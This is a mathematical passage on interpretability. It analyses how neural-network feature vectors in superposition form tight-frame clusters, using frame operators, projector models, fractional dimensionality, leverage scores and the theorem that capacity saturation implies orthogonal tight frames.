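The matrix I − J/3 subtracts from three numbers their average. Subtracting the average a second time changes nothing, because the average is now zero, so this symmetric matrix is a projector. The pair's block is likewise 2(I − J/2). If E_triangle and E_pair are the 5-by-5 matrices with these projectors in the matching blocks and zeros elsewhere, then

M = (3/2) E_triangle + 2 E_pair.

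King and Schnoor show why the Gram matrix M = WᵀW of any tight frame is a multiple of a projector. If WWᵀ = A·I, then M² = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)W = A·M, so M/A equals its own square. Conversely, every positive multiple of a projector is the Gram matrix of some tight frame.

For any W, the nonzero eigenvalues that M and F share also have eigenspaces of the same dimension in both matrices, another standard result in *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications*. In the example, both matrices have the eigenvalue 3/2 twice and the eigenvalue 2 once, and M also has the eigenvalue 0 twice. Ivanov and colleagues use a formula that turns the projectors of M into those of F. If E_e is the projector onto the eigenspace of M with eigenvalue λ_e > 0, then

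P_e = λ_e⁻¹ W E_e Wᵀ

is the projector onto the eigenspace of F with the same eigenvalue.

The formula works from right to left. Wᵀ turns an activation into a list of readouts, one per feature. E_e keeps the part of that list inside the chosen eigenspace of M, and W turns the result back into an activation. Applying Wᵀ and W multiplies this part of the activation by λ_e, so the formula divides by λ_e. For the activation (a, b, c), the readouts of heads and tails are c and −c. Their average is zero, so the pair's projector, E_pair, leaves them unchanged and sets the other three readouts to zero. W turns the list into (0, 0, 2c), and dividing by 2 gives (0, 0, c), the part of the activation on the coin's line.

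To prove that P_e is a projector, multiply it by itself:

P_e² = λ_e⁻² W E_e (WᵀW) E_e Wᵀ
= λ_e⁻² W E_e M E_e Wᵀ
= λ_e⁻¹ W E_e E_e Wᵀ
= λ_e⁻¹ W E_e Wᵀ = P_e.

In the first line, multiplying P_e by itself puts WᵀW, which is M, in the middle. E_e maps every vector into an eigenspace of M with eigenvalue λ_e, so M E_e = λ_e E_e, and this factor cancels one of the two divisions by λ_e. Since E_e is itself a projector, E_e E_e = E_e. P_e is also symmetric, because transposing W E_e Wᵀ reverses the order of the three matrices and transposes each one, which gives W E_e Wᵀ again.

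The same steps show that the projectors for two different eigenvalues λ_e and λ_f are orthogonal:

P_e P_f = λ_e⁻¹ λ_f⁻¹ W E_e M E_f Wᵀ = λ_e⁻¹ W E_e E_f Wᵀ = 0.

M appears in the middle again and multiplies the output of E_f by λ_f, which leaves the product E_e E_f. This product projects a list onto one eigenspace and then onto another. Because M is symmetric, these eigenspaces are orthogonal, so E_e E_f = 0 and therefore P_e P_f = 0. Since P_e is symmetric, (P_e u)·(P_f v) = u·(P_e P_f v) = 0, so any vector P_e u is orthogonal to any vector P_f v.

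These projectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, add up to F. By definition, λ_e P_e = W E_e Wᵀ. Summing over the nonzero eigenvalues gives W(I − E_0)Wᵀ, where E_0 is the projector onto the lists that M sends to zero. If Mx = 0, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀMx = 0, so Wx = 0. Hence W E_0 = 0, and the sum is WWᵀ = F. Multiplying this sum by P_e gives F P_e = λ_e P_e, because all the other terms vanish, so P_e projects onto vectors that F multiplies by λ_e.

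The proof does not depend on triangles, unit lengths or separate clusters, so every weight matrix has a projector model. The five features are special in that each of their vectors lies entirely inside one eigenspace, which may not hold for an arbitrary W.

The eigenspaces of a weighted sum of projectors can differ from the projectors' own subspaces. Aceska and Kaczanowski describe fusion frames, which are collections of subspaces that may overlap. A fusion frame's operator is the sum of the projectors onto its subspaces. One of their examples adds the projectors onto two planes, one made up of vectors (x, y, 0) and the other of vectors (x, y, y). The sum has eigenvalue 2 on the line the planes share, and about 1.71 and 0.29 on two other lines, so neither plane is an eigenspace. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the eigenspaces match the clusters because the plane and the line are orthogonal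 and have different coefficients.

### Why each cluster has one dimension fewer than features

The triangle has three features in two dimensions, and the pair has two features in one dimension. In both cases the vectors sum to zero. For the triangle, the first coordinates give ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 and the second give √3/2 − √3/2 = 0. Each vector is therefore the negative of the sum of the others in its cluster, so it lies in their span.

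The vectors of any regular simplex also sum to zero. Ivanov and colleagues take p unit vectors in which every pair has inner product −1/(p − 1), and compute the inner product of one of them with the sum of all p. Its inner product with itself is 1, and its inner products with the other p − 1 vectors add up to −1, so the total is zero. The sum is therefore orthogonal to every vector in the cluster, and hence to itself, which means it is the zero vector.

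The simplex loses exactly one dimension. Its Gram matrix is

M = (p/(p − 1)) (I − J/p),

which sends a list to zero only if all its entries are equal. The vectors therefore span p − 1 dimensions, with coefficient p/(p − 1). That gives 2 for the pair, 3/2 for the triangle and 4/3 for the tetrahedron. A pentagon's vectors also sum to zero, but the five of them span only two dimensions, so they satisfy two more independent relations besides that one.

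Representing three features in two dimensions can give different inputs the same activation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning red, green and blue to the corners of a triangle. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activation, because the salmon has 2/3 more of each colour and equal amounts of all three cancel. The projector subtracts the average from each list, leaving (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) in both cases. The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours are present and none has a negative value. The smallest value must then be zero, which determines how much to add to or subtract from all three.

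### What the projector model keeps and discards

The sum (3/2) P_triangle + 2 P_pair specifies a plane, a line and how crowded each one is. It also determines the frame potential, which is the sum of all squared inner products between features. Aceska and Kaczanowski note that the frame potential equals the trace of F². The triangle contributes 2·(3/2)² = 9/2 and the pair contributes 2² = 4. Squaring and adding the entries in each block of M gives the same totals.

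F alone shows that a plane has coefficient 3/2, but not which features' vectors lie in that plane or how the triangle is rotated within it. If W is also available, the projectors can sort the features. P_triangle leaves the vectors for rock, paper and scissors unchanged and sends those for heads and tails to zero, regardless of column order.

F also does not depend on the signs of the vectors. If the tails vector is reversed, it equals the heads vector, and no decoder can tell heads from tails. But W_tails W_tailsᵀ stays the same because the two minus signs cancel, and the coefficient is still 2. Reversing rock has a milder effect. Its inner products with paper and scissors change from −½ to +½, so with zero biases a ReLU no longer removes the interference that an active rock causes. F is again unchanged. Aceska and Kaczanowski describe a similar case with two frames, one of which is used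 to reconstruct vectors from their inner products with the other. Reversing one vector leaves the total of squared inner products between the frames unchanged, but the reconstruction no longer works.

The frame operator does not determine even the number of features unless their lengths are known. Two perpendicular vectors of squared length 3/2 in the triangle's plane have the same frame operator as the three unit vectors, but do not interfere with each other.

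Finally, clusters with equal coefficients merge. Add a second coin, with its own heads and tails on a fourth axis orthogonal to everything else. M gains a third block, but F still has only two nonzero eigenvalues:

F = (3/2) P_triangle + 2 P_coins,

where P_coins projects onto the plane that contains both coins' lines. F stretches every vector in that plane by 2. One can split P_coins into a projector for each coin, but any other pair of perpendicular lines in the plane would give the same sum, so finding the coins requires going back to the feature vectors.

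## What the coefficients say about clusters

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the triangle's plane has three features in two dimensions and a coefficient of 3/2. The coin's line is more crowded, with two features in one dimension and a coefficient of 2. Inferring the clusters from a list of coefficients is harder, because a coefficient depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their number, and clusters and eigenspaces do not always match one to one.

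### Crowding and interference

As the trace showed, the coefficient of a tight cluster is its total squared length divided by its dimension, or n/d for n unit vectors. The same number measures interference. Take a unit vector W_i in a tight cluster with coefficient λ. Features outside the cluster are orthogonal to it and contribute nothing, so

Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = W_iᵀFW_i = λ.

The term for j = i is 1. The squared inner products with all the other features therefore add up to λ − 1, and D_i, which is 1 divided by the whole sum, equals 1/λ. For the shapes found in small networks, with vectors of length 1, this gives:

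| Shape | Features / dimensions | λ | D_i = 1/λ | Squared overlap with other features, λ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4/3 | 4/3 | ¾ | ⅓ |
| Triangle | 3/2 | 3/2 | ⅔ | ½ |
| Opposite pair | 2/1 | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5/2 | 5/2 | ⅖ | 3/2 |
| Square antiprism, if tight | 8/3 | 8/3 | ⅜ | 5/3 |

A feature with a dimension to itself has λ = 1 and no overlap. Squaring removes the sign of the overlap, so the last column can't be read as a ranking by training loss. All the overlap in an opposite pair is negative, and the toy network's ReLU removes it whenever only one feature is active, but part of the pentagon's overlap is positive.

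The antiprism is the only shape in the table that must have a particular height to have a single coefficient. Its eight vectors end on two squares at heights h and −h, and its frame operator has eigenvalue 4(1 − h²) for horizontal directions and 8h² for the vertical one. These are equal only when h² = 1/3, so a taller or flatter antiprism has two coefficients.

Tight clusters have the least total interference possible for their size. *Random Tight Frames* (Ehler, 2011) cites a theorem of Benedetto and Fickus about n unit vectors in d dimensions. When n is at least d, the sum of their squared inner products has a minimum of n²/d, which is reached exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. Shayne Waldron extended the bound to vectors of any length, where the minimum is the square of the sum of the squared lengths, divided by d. A tight cluster's coefficient is therefore also the lowest average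 interference that its features could have in that many dimensions, counting each feature's overlap with itself.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, who call D_i the capacity of a feature, give it a statistical meaning. Suppose the feature values are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The readout W_i·h then has covariance ‖W_i‖² with the true value x_i, and its variance is Σ_j (W_i·W_j)². The squared correlation between the two is

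‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = D_i.

In an opposite pair, half the variance of each linear readout comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. A ReLU readout can be much more accurate than a linear one on sparse inputs, including for such a pair.

### Longer vectors

If every vector in a cluster becomes c times longer, the coefficient λ grows by a factor of c² and the number of features stays the same. A triangle whose vectors have squared length 4/3 therefore has coefficient 2, the same as an opposite pair of unit vectors. For denser shapes, a smaller change in length is enough to make one shape's coefficient match another's. The pentagons in the networks of Elhage and colleagues had vectors slightly longer than 1, and lengthening a pentagon's unit vectors by 3.3% raises its coefficient from 5/2 to 8/3, the value for a tight antiprism of unit vectors.

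The fractional dimensionality does not have this problem. In a tight cluster with vectors of any length,

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ,

and scaling the whole cluster multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The enlarged pentagon still has D_i = ⅖. Since the squared lengths in the cluster add up to λd, its D_i add up to d, so every tight cluster uses a whole number of dimensions.

Lengthening a single vector has a different effect. Scherlis and colleagues point out that if the cluster stays tight, the lengthened vector gains capacity and becomes more nearly orthogonal to the others. One can follow this in the plane. Start with the triangle, keep W₂ and W₃ at length 1, lengthen W₁, and adjust the angles so that the three vectors remain a tight frame:

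| Squared length of W₁ | λ | Angle between W₁ and each of the others | D₁ | D₂ and D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 120° | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/2 | 7/4 | 111° | 6/7 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 90° | 1 | 1/2 |

The D_i add up to 2 in every row. In the last row, W₂ and W₃ are now an opposite pair and W₁ is orthogonal to both, so the cluster has split in two. After the split, the length of W₁ can change without affecting any D_i. At the moment of the split, however, one line holds a single long vector and the other holds two unit vectors, so F is still 2 times the identity and the two clusters cannot be identified from F alone.

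Scherlis and colleagues think the freedom to scale clusters separately may help explain why the networks of Elhage and colleagues form small ones. A single large cluster can divide its dimensions among features in any proportions, provided no feature gets more than one dimension, but the proportions then fix the relative lengths of the vectors. Small clusters must each use a whole number of dimensions, but the lengths of their vectors are easier to adjust. In the model Scherlis and colleagues solved, which computes a weighted sum of squared inputs, the best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway, and all the features that share dimensions form one large cluster. The explanation fits both models, but this does not show that the need for adjustable lengths causes the small clusters.

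### How a feature divides among eigenspaces

So far each vector has lain inside one eigenspace of F. In general it has a part in several of them. For feature i and eigenspace e, Ivanov and colleagues define the share

p_{i,e} = ‖P_e W_i‖² / ‖W_i‖²,

where P_e is the projector onto the eigenspace. The parts P_e W_i are orthogonal to one another and add up to W_i, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to ‖W_i‖². The shares of a feature are therefore non-negative and sum to 1, like probabilities. The list of shares, with each eigenspace's eigenvalue attached, is the feature's spectral measure. Reordering the features only relabels these lists, and rotating activation space turns the vectors and the eigenspaces together, so neither changes the shares.

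The link to D_i takes a few lines. The denominator in the definition of D_i is

Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = W_iᵀ (Σ_j W_jW_jᵀ) W_i = W_iᵀFW_i.

Replacing F by Σ_e λ_e P_e turns this into

W_iᵀFW_i = Σ_e λ_e ‖P_e W_i‖² = ‖W_i‖² Σ_e p_{i,e} λ_e.

The last sum is the mean of the eigenvalues, weighted by the shares of feature i. Call it λ̄_i. Dividing ‖W_i‖⁴ by ‖W_i‖² λ̄_i leaves

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ̄_i.

This holds for every nonzero column of any matrix W, whether or not its features form clusters or tight frames. The formula for a tight cluster is the special case where the feature's entire share is in one eigenspace.

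Three unit vectors in the plane are enough to show the general case. Let W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0, 1) and W₃ = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them. Then

```
F =   3/2   1/2
      1/2   3/2
```

with eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). W₃ lies entirely on the first line, so its mean eigenvalue is 2 and D₃ = ½. W₁ and W₂ are each at 45° to both lines. Half of their squared length lies on each, their mean eigenvalue is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, and D₁ = D₂ = ⅔. A direct check for W₁ gives 1 + 0 + ½ = 3/2 for the sum of squared inner products, as it should.

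The three D_i sum to 11/6, about 1.83, although the vectors span two dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the sum equals the rank only if each feature lies in a single eigenspace.

W₁ and W₂ have the same D_i as the features of a triangle, but they are not part of one. A triangle's features have all their share at eigenvalue 3/2, whereas W₁ and W₂ have theirs at 2 and 1, and F has no eigenvalue 3/2 at all. A plot of D_i alone would put the two cases on the same line. The spread of the eigenvalues around their mean tells them apart, and Ivanov and colleagues show how to compute it without finding any eigenspaces. The variance of λ under the shares of feature i is

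‖FW_i − λ̄_iW_i‖² / ‖W_i‖².

For W₁, FW₁ = (3/2, 1/2), and subtracting (3/2)W₁ leaves (0, 1/2), so the variance is 1/4. A number that is 2 half the time and 1 otherwise has the same variance. The variance is zero for W₃ and for every feature in a triangle.

The split can also be too small to notice in D_i. A square antiprism whose edges all have the same length is slightly flatter than the tight one. Its eigenvalues are about 2.96 in the horizontal plane and 2.09 along the vertical axis. Each feature has 74% of its squared length in the plane and 26% on the axis, so the weighted mean eigenvalue is 2.73 and D_i = 0.366, compared with 0.375 for the tight antiprism. The two values would be hard to distinguish on a scatter plot of trained features, even though the projector model has one eigenspace for the tight shape and two for the equal-edged one.

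### Clusters with equal coefficients

In the three-vector example, one cluster spreads over two eigenspaces. Several clusters can also share one eigenspace, as the two coins did earlier, and this sharing is the main obstacle to identifying clusters from F.

The fully merged case is easy to produce. The 30-dimensional networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged features in opposite pairs in one range of sparsity. An ideal version of such a network would have 60 unit vectors on 30 perpendicular lines, so its frame operator would be 2 times the identity. The projector model would then have only one coefficient and one projector for all 30 separate clusters, and that projector would leave every activation unchanged.

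A single coefficient does not even imply that there are several clusters to find. For example, the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines. A second set has unit vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, which are the three vectors from the previous example plus one along the direction that had eigenvalue 1. Both sets have F = 2I, and in both, every feature has all its share at eigenvalue 2 and D_i = ½. The squared inner products also sum to 8 in both sets, and M has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0.

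The entries of M differ. Writing s for 1/√2, about 0.71, they are

```
two opposite pairs        0°, 45°, 90°, 135°

 1  -1   0   0             1   s   0  -s
-1   1   0   0             s   1   s   0
 0   0   1  -1             0   s   1   s
 0   0  -1   1            -s   0   s   1
```

Following the nonzero entries from feature to feature, as before, sorts the first set into two pairs. The second set does not split, because each feature overlaps with its two neighbours, linking all four in a closed loop. Cahill, Mixon and Strawn (2013), in *Connectivity and Irreducibility of Algebraic Varieties of Finite Unit Norm Tight Frames*, cite the general result that a frame divides into groups spanning orthogonal subspaces exactly when the graph linking features with nonzero inner products is disconnected. Elhage and colleagues drew much the same graph for their trained networks, weighting each link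 by the size of the inner product, and identified its disconnected parts with the factors of a tegum product.

No calculation based on F alone could replace the graph, because sets with different clusters can have the same F. If we start with the two opposite pairs, keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) fixed, and rotate the other two vectors together, F stays at 2I throughout, since two perpendicular unit vectors in a plane contribute the identity matrix to F whatever their orientation. A clockwise turn of 135° brings the rotated vectors to 45° and 135°, which gives the second set. Cahill and colleagues prove more generally that, in d dimensions with d at least 2, any two tight frames of n unit vectors are connected by a continuous path through other such frames, provided n is at least d + 2. The frame operator stays at (n/d)I along the path, while clusters may form and dissolve.

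Ivanov and colleagues group features by eigenvalue in their theorem on tight frames, so the two opposite pairs count as one group of four. Scherlis and colleagues divide the space into as many orthogonal subspaces as the feature vectors allow and study each subspace separately, so the pairs remain separate groups. The two groupings agree when all the clusters are tight and have different coefficients.

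### Nearly equal coefficients

In a trained network, inner products that should be zero are usually only small, and coefficients that should be equal differ slightly. F may then have two eigenspaces where the ideal arrangement has one. These eigenspaces can point in quite different directions from the two clusters, so they don't reliably identify the clusters.

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a two-by-two example of the difficulty, which translates directly into feature vectors. Take two opposite pairs on the coordinate axes, with squared lengths of 1.01 for the horizontal pair and 0.99 for the vertical one. Their frame operator is on the left:

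```
unequal lengths        equal lengths, tilted

2.02    0              2.00   0.02
 0     1.98            0.02   2.00
```

In the matrix on the right, all four vectors have length 1, but each line tilts towards the other by about 0.3°, so vectors from different pairs have inner products of ±0.01. Both matrices have eigenvalues 2.02 and 1.98. The eigenspaces on the left are the two lines that contain the pairs, while those on the right are the diagonals, at nearly 45° to every feature. A feature therefore has all of its squared length in one eigenspace on the left, but about half in each on the right. Its D_i is almost the same in both matrices, because D_i depends only on the mean, and the mean of 2.02 and 1.98 is 2.

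Eigenvalues themselves are stable. By Weyl's inequality, adding a noise matrix to F moves each eigenvalue by at most the size of the noise, meaning the largest factor by which the noise matrix stretches any vector. How far the eigenspaces turn depends also on the gaps between eigenvalues. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise, and Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a convenient version. If θ is the angle by which noise turns an eigenvector, then

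sin θ ≤ 2 × (size of the noise) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue).

The two matrices above differ by a matrix of size 0.028, and the gap is 0.04, so the bound on the sine of the angle is 1.4, which allows any angle. The coefficients of the triangle and the opposite pair are ½ apart, so the same amount of noise could turn the pair's line by at most 6.5°. A pentagon and a tight antiprism of unit vectors are only ⅙ apart, so the guarantee for them is at least three times weaker. The older form of the theorem uses the gap between eigenvalues of the clean matrix and those of the noisy one. Yu and colleagues prove a version that needs the gaps of only one matrix. Either matrix will do, so one can use the gaps of a trained network's F.

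Ivanov and colleagues use a related formula for how eigenspaces move under a small change, again with the differences between eigenvalues in the denominators. Both results suggest pooling eigenvalues that lie close together. The bound for a group of eigenvalues involves only the gaps between the group and the rest, so in the example the plane containing both pairs is reliable even though the two lines within it are not. The inner products can then be used to sort the features in the plane into pairs. This is easy here because the entries within a pair are close to −1 and the entries between pairs are ±0.01.

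The sorting is less certain for large clusters. In a regular simplex of 101 unit vectors, every inner product between different vectors is −0.01, so a cut-off that removes the noise between the two pairs would also remove every link in the simplex. The simplex's coefficient of 1.01 would not help much either, because it is close to 1, the value for features that do not interfere.

### The overall distribution of eigenvalues

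Researchers studied the eigenvalues of weight matrices well before anyone applied frame operators to superposition. They usually plot the empirical spectral density, a histogram of all the eigenvalues of a layer's WᵀW, which is often multiplied by a scaling factor. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that during training this histogram tends to lose the shape expected of a random matrix and develop a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest.

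A histogram of this kind shows how squared length is distributed over directions. It does not show which features use them. Two sets of three unit vectors from earlier make the difference concrete:

| Set | Eigenvalues of F | D_i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | ½, ½, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 | 2 and 1 | ⅔, ⅔, ½ | 1.83 |

The histograms are identical. In the first set, each feature lies in one eigenspace, and the third shares its dimension with no other feature. In the second set, two features are split evenly across eigenspaces, and every feature has some interference. More generally, multiplying W on the right by any orthogonal matrix Q leaves F unchanged, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, but it replaces the columns of W with new combinations of them.

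The average number of dimensions per feature, which Elhage and colleagues measured first, is also a global quantity. It is the reciprocal of F's mean eigenvalue, so its plateau at ½ corresponds to a mean eigenvalue of 2.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed histograms may be a sign of features concentrated in single eigenspaces. They base this on an analogy with physics, where random matrices with heavy-tailed statistics can have eigenvectors concentrated on a few coordinates. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly in large models, and the two sets in the table show that eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine whether features are concentrated this way. Computing the shares requires the feature vectors, which can't be read directly from a language model's weight matrices. A column of such a matrix usually holds the outgoing weights of one neuron, so its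 shares describe that neuron rather than a feature.

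## When every feature lies in a single subspace

In a small network whose feature vectors are the columns of W, one can test whether the features lie in separate subspaces by comparing the sum of the D_i with the rank of W, without computing any eigenspaces. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the D_i of well-packed features added up to the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the sum can never exceed the rank of W, and that it equals the rank only if every feature vector lies wholly in one eigenspace of F. They call this equality capacity saturation, and they call the property that each feature lies in one eigenspace spectral localization. When the sum equals the rank, the features form mutually orthogonal groups, and each group is a tight frame.

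### Why the total cannot exceed the rank

The proof compares D_i with a second measure of how much of the space a feature uses, its leverage score

ℓ_i = W_iᵀF⁺W_i.

F⁺, the pseudoinverse of F, has the same eigenspaces as F. Where F multiplies by a nonzero λ, F⁺ multiplies by 1/λ, and where F sends vectors to zero, F⁺ does too. If F is invertible, F⁺ is the ordinary inverse.

The leverage scores add up to the rank of W. Each ℓ_i is the trace of F⁺W_iW_iᵀ, so their sum is the trace of F⁺F. In the span of the features, F multiplies each of its eigenvectors by an eigenvalue λ and F⁺ multiplies it by 1/λ, so F⁺F leaves every vector in the span unchanged. It sends every vector orthogonal to the span to zero. F⁺F is therefore the projector onto the span, and its trace is the dimension of the span, which is the rank of W.

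It remains to show that D_i is at most ℓ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (a·b)² ≤ ‖a‖²‖b‖² for any two vectors, with equality only when they are parallel. Let a be W_i with its part in each eigenspace multiplied by √λ, and let b be W_i with each part divided by √λ. In a·b the two factors cancel, so

a·b = ‖W_i‖², ‖a‖² = W_iᵀFW_i, ‖b‖² = W_iᵀF⁺W_i = ℓ_i.

The inequality becomes ‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i) ℓ_i. Since W_iᵀFW_i is the denominator of D_i, dividing by it gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i. Adding over all features,

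Σ D_i ≤ Σ ℓ_i = rank(W).

A feature with no vector contributes zero to both sums.

Suppose the total equals the rank. Since no D_i can exceed its ℓ_i, D_i = ℓ_i for every feature. Then a and b are parallel for each nonzero W_i. The part of W_i in each eigenspace is multiplied by √λ in a and by 1/√λ in b, and the ratio of these factors is λ. Because a and b are parallel, this ratio must be the same in every eigenspace where W_i has a nonzero part. W_i therefore lies in a single eigenspace, so FW_i = λW_i.

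The shares p_{i,e} from the previous section give another way to see this. D_i is ‖W_i‖² divided by the feature's mean eigenvalue, and ℓ_i is ‖W_i‖² times the mean of 1/λ, with the same weights. Hence

D_i / ℓ_i = 1 / (mean of λ × mean of 1/λ).

For positive numbers, the product of these two means is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the numbers are the same. (The proof in the main text of *Spectral Superposition* has a misprint here, with the mean of 1/λ in the formula for D_i. The appendix has the correct formula, and the theorem stands.)

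The three-vector example from the previous section, whose frame operator has eigenvalues 2 and 1, falls slightly short of the bound.

| Feature vector | D_i | ℓ_i | ℓ_i − D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| (0, 1) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 11/6 | 2 | 1/6 |

The third vector is an eigenvector and loses nothing. The other two account for the whole shortfall.

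### From eigenvectors to tight frames

Once every feature vector is an eigenvector of F, the rest follows quickly. Sort the features by eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so features in different groups do not interfere. Let v be any vector in the span of the group with eigenvalue λ_k. Because v is a combination of eigenvectors with that eigenvalue, Fv = λ_k v. But Fv is also Σ_i (W_i·v)W_i, and every term from another group is zero. The group's own vectors therefore satisfy

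Σ_{i in group k} (W_i·v) W_i = λ_k v,

which is the definition of a tight frame. Each projector in F = Σ λ_k P_k now projects onto the span of one group of features.

The converse also holds. As the previous section showed, the D_i in a tight cluster add up to its dimension, so the D_i across orthogonal tight clusters add up to the rank. Capacity is therefore saturated exactly when the features divide into orthogonal tight frames, counting a single frame as a division.

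### The same theorem in 2022

Scherlis and colleagues had already derived this structure. They call a weight matrix efficient when its capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and they prove that W is efficient exactly when

W = QBP.

Here P reorders the features, Q rotates or reflects activation space, and B has rectangular blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block is a multiple of a semi-orthogonal matrix, one whose rows are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The columns of such a block form a tight frame, so each block corresponds to one cluster. Scherlis and colleagues also restate the condition in terms of the singular values of W, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of F. In that form, no feature can have components along directions with different singular values, which is the same condition as spectral localization.

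Scherlis and colleagues first divide the features into as many orthogonal groups as possible, then show that each group has a single coefficient. Ivanov and colleagues' proof goes in the opposite direction, starting from the eigenvectors. The later paper also describes what happens when the total falls slightly short.

The leverage score also appears in the earlier paper, as an alternative definition of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues noted that every full-rank matrix is efficient under this definition. They also suspected, without checking, that it measures how well the best linear readout recovers a feature. This is correct if the feature values are uncorrelated with variance 1. The activation h then has covariance matrix F, and its covariance with x_i is W_i. By the standard formula for linear regression, the best linear prediction of x_i from h explains a fraction W_iᵀF⁺W_i = ℓ_i of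 the variance of x_i. The readout W_i·h explains the fraction D_i. Capacity is therefore saturated when, for every feature, no linear readout explains more of the variance than W_i·h.

### How a loss function divides capacity

Scherlis and colleagues explain why training would saturate the bound by treating capacity as a limited resource. If giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, the best network uses all the available capacity. Features that share dimensions must then all reduce the loss by the same amount per extra unit of capacity, since otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature whose reduction per unit is still larger than this at D_i = 1 gets a full dimension, and one whose reduction is smaller even at D_i = 0 gets none.

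They solved one case exactly. The network must learn the sum Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and its output is ‖Wx‖² plus a constant. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and k is the average of x_i⁴, which increases as features become sparser. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

For k above 3, the best allocation is

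D_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ is whatever makes the total equal m. For k of 3 or less, no features share, and the m most important ones get a dimension each.

Scherlis and colleagues introduce λ as a multiplier for the budget, and it is also a coefficient of the projector model. In their solution, every sharing feature has ‖W_i‖² = λD_i, and in a saturated arrangement the ratio of ‖W_i‖² to D_i is the feature's eigenvalue. All the sharing features therefore belong to one eigenspace with coefficient λ. A feature with its own dimension has squared length v_i, which is larger than λ.

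For example, a model might have two dimensions, k = 5, and four features with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.3. If the nonzero values are uniformly distributed around zero, k = 5 means that each feature is active on 36% of inputs. The rule becomes D_i = 2v_i/λ − 1, and λ = 4/3 makes the D_i total 2. The first feature gets a whole dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the fourth gets nothing. The second and third features lie on the same line, each with squared length 2/3, and F has the coefficients 3 and 4/3.

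When many features share dimensions in this model, they form the single large cluster described in the previous section, but small clusters are also possible under the quadratic loss. The loss depends on the angles between features only through the sum of all squared inner products. Six equally important features in three dimensions could form three perpendicular opposite pairs, or lie along the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, where no two are orthogonal. Both arrangements are tight frames with the same coefficient, so they have the same loss. Saturating capacity therefore does not by itself favor small clusters.

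### Stationary points of the frame potential

Frame theorists studied the minima of the frame potential, the sum of all squared inner products, two decades before the theorem about neural networks. The lower bound n²/d from the previous section comes from Fickus and Benedetto's *Finite normalized tight frames* (2003). *A Short Proof for the Characterisation of Tight Frames* (Ambrus, 2014) restates a stronger result from the same work, that every local minimum of the frame potential among unit vectors is also a global minimum.

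The first half of Ambrus's proof gives another derivation of spectral localization. Rotating one vector W_i by a small angle towards a unit vector v orthogonal to it changes the frame potential at the rate 4 v·(FW_i). At a stationary point this rate must be zero for every such v, so FW_i has no part orthogonal to W_i, and W_i is an eigenvector of F. For sets of unit vectors, the stationary points of the frame potential are therefore exactly the arrangements that saturate capacity.

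The second half shows that stationary points with two or more coefficients are not minima. The vectors in the cluster with the largest coefficient are linearly dependent, so some combination Σ c_iW_i is zero. Tilting each W_i towards a vector from a cluster with a smaller coefficient, by an angle proportional to c_i, lowers the potential.

The rock-paper-scissors example has such a direction. Its frame potential is 8.5, and the minimum for five unit vectors in three dimensions is 25/3, about 8.33. Heads and tails are the more crowded cluster and add up to zero. If both tilt by an angle δ towards rock, the potential falls by about 2δ². *Frames for Subspaces of C^N* (Hirn and Widemann, 2007) gives a version of the theorem for vectors confined to a subspace. It implies that the triangle and the pair are each already at the minimum for their own subspace, so the potential can fall only if vectors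 leave their subspace.

Yet Elhage and colleagues found triangular bipyramids in trained networks. A loss that counted only squared interference would have pushed the features out of that arrangement. The tilt makes heads and tails less exactly opposite, which shrinks their large negative inner product, but it also gives both of them a positive inner product with rock. Because of the ReLU, the first change reduces the autoencoder's loss only slightly, while the second increases it.

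### Vectors of unequal length

With unequal lengths, squared interference alone can split the features into clusters. *Physical laws governing finite tight frames* (Casazza and Fickus, 2003) classifies the arrangements that minimise the frame potential when the lengths are fixed. *Toric Symplectic Geometry and Full Spark Frames* (Needham and Shonkwiler, 2021) states which lengths are compatible with which eigenvalues. The squared lengths must add up to the same total as the eigenvalues, and for every k the k largest squared lengths must add up to no more than the k largest eigenvalues.

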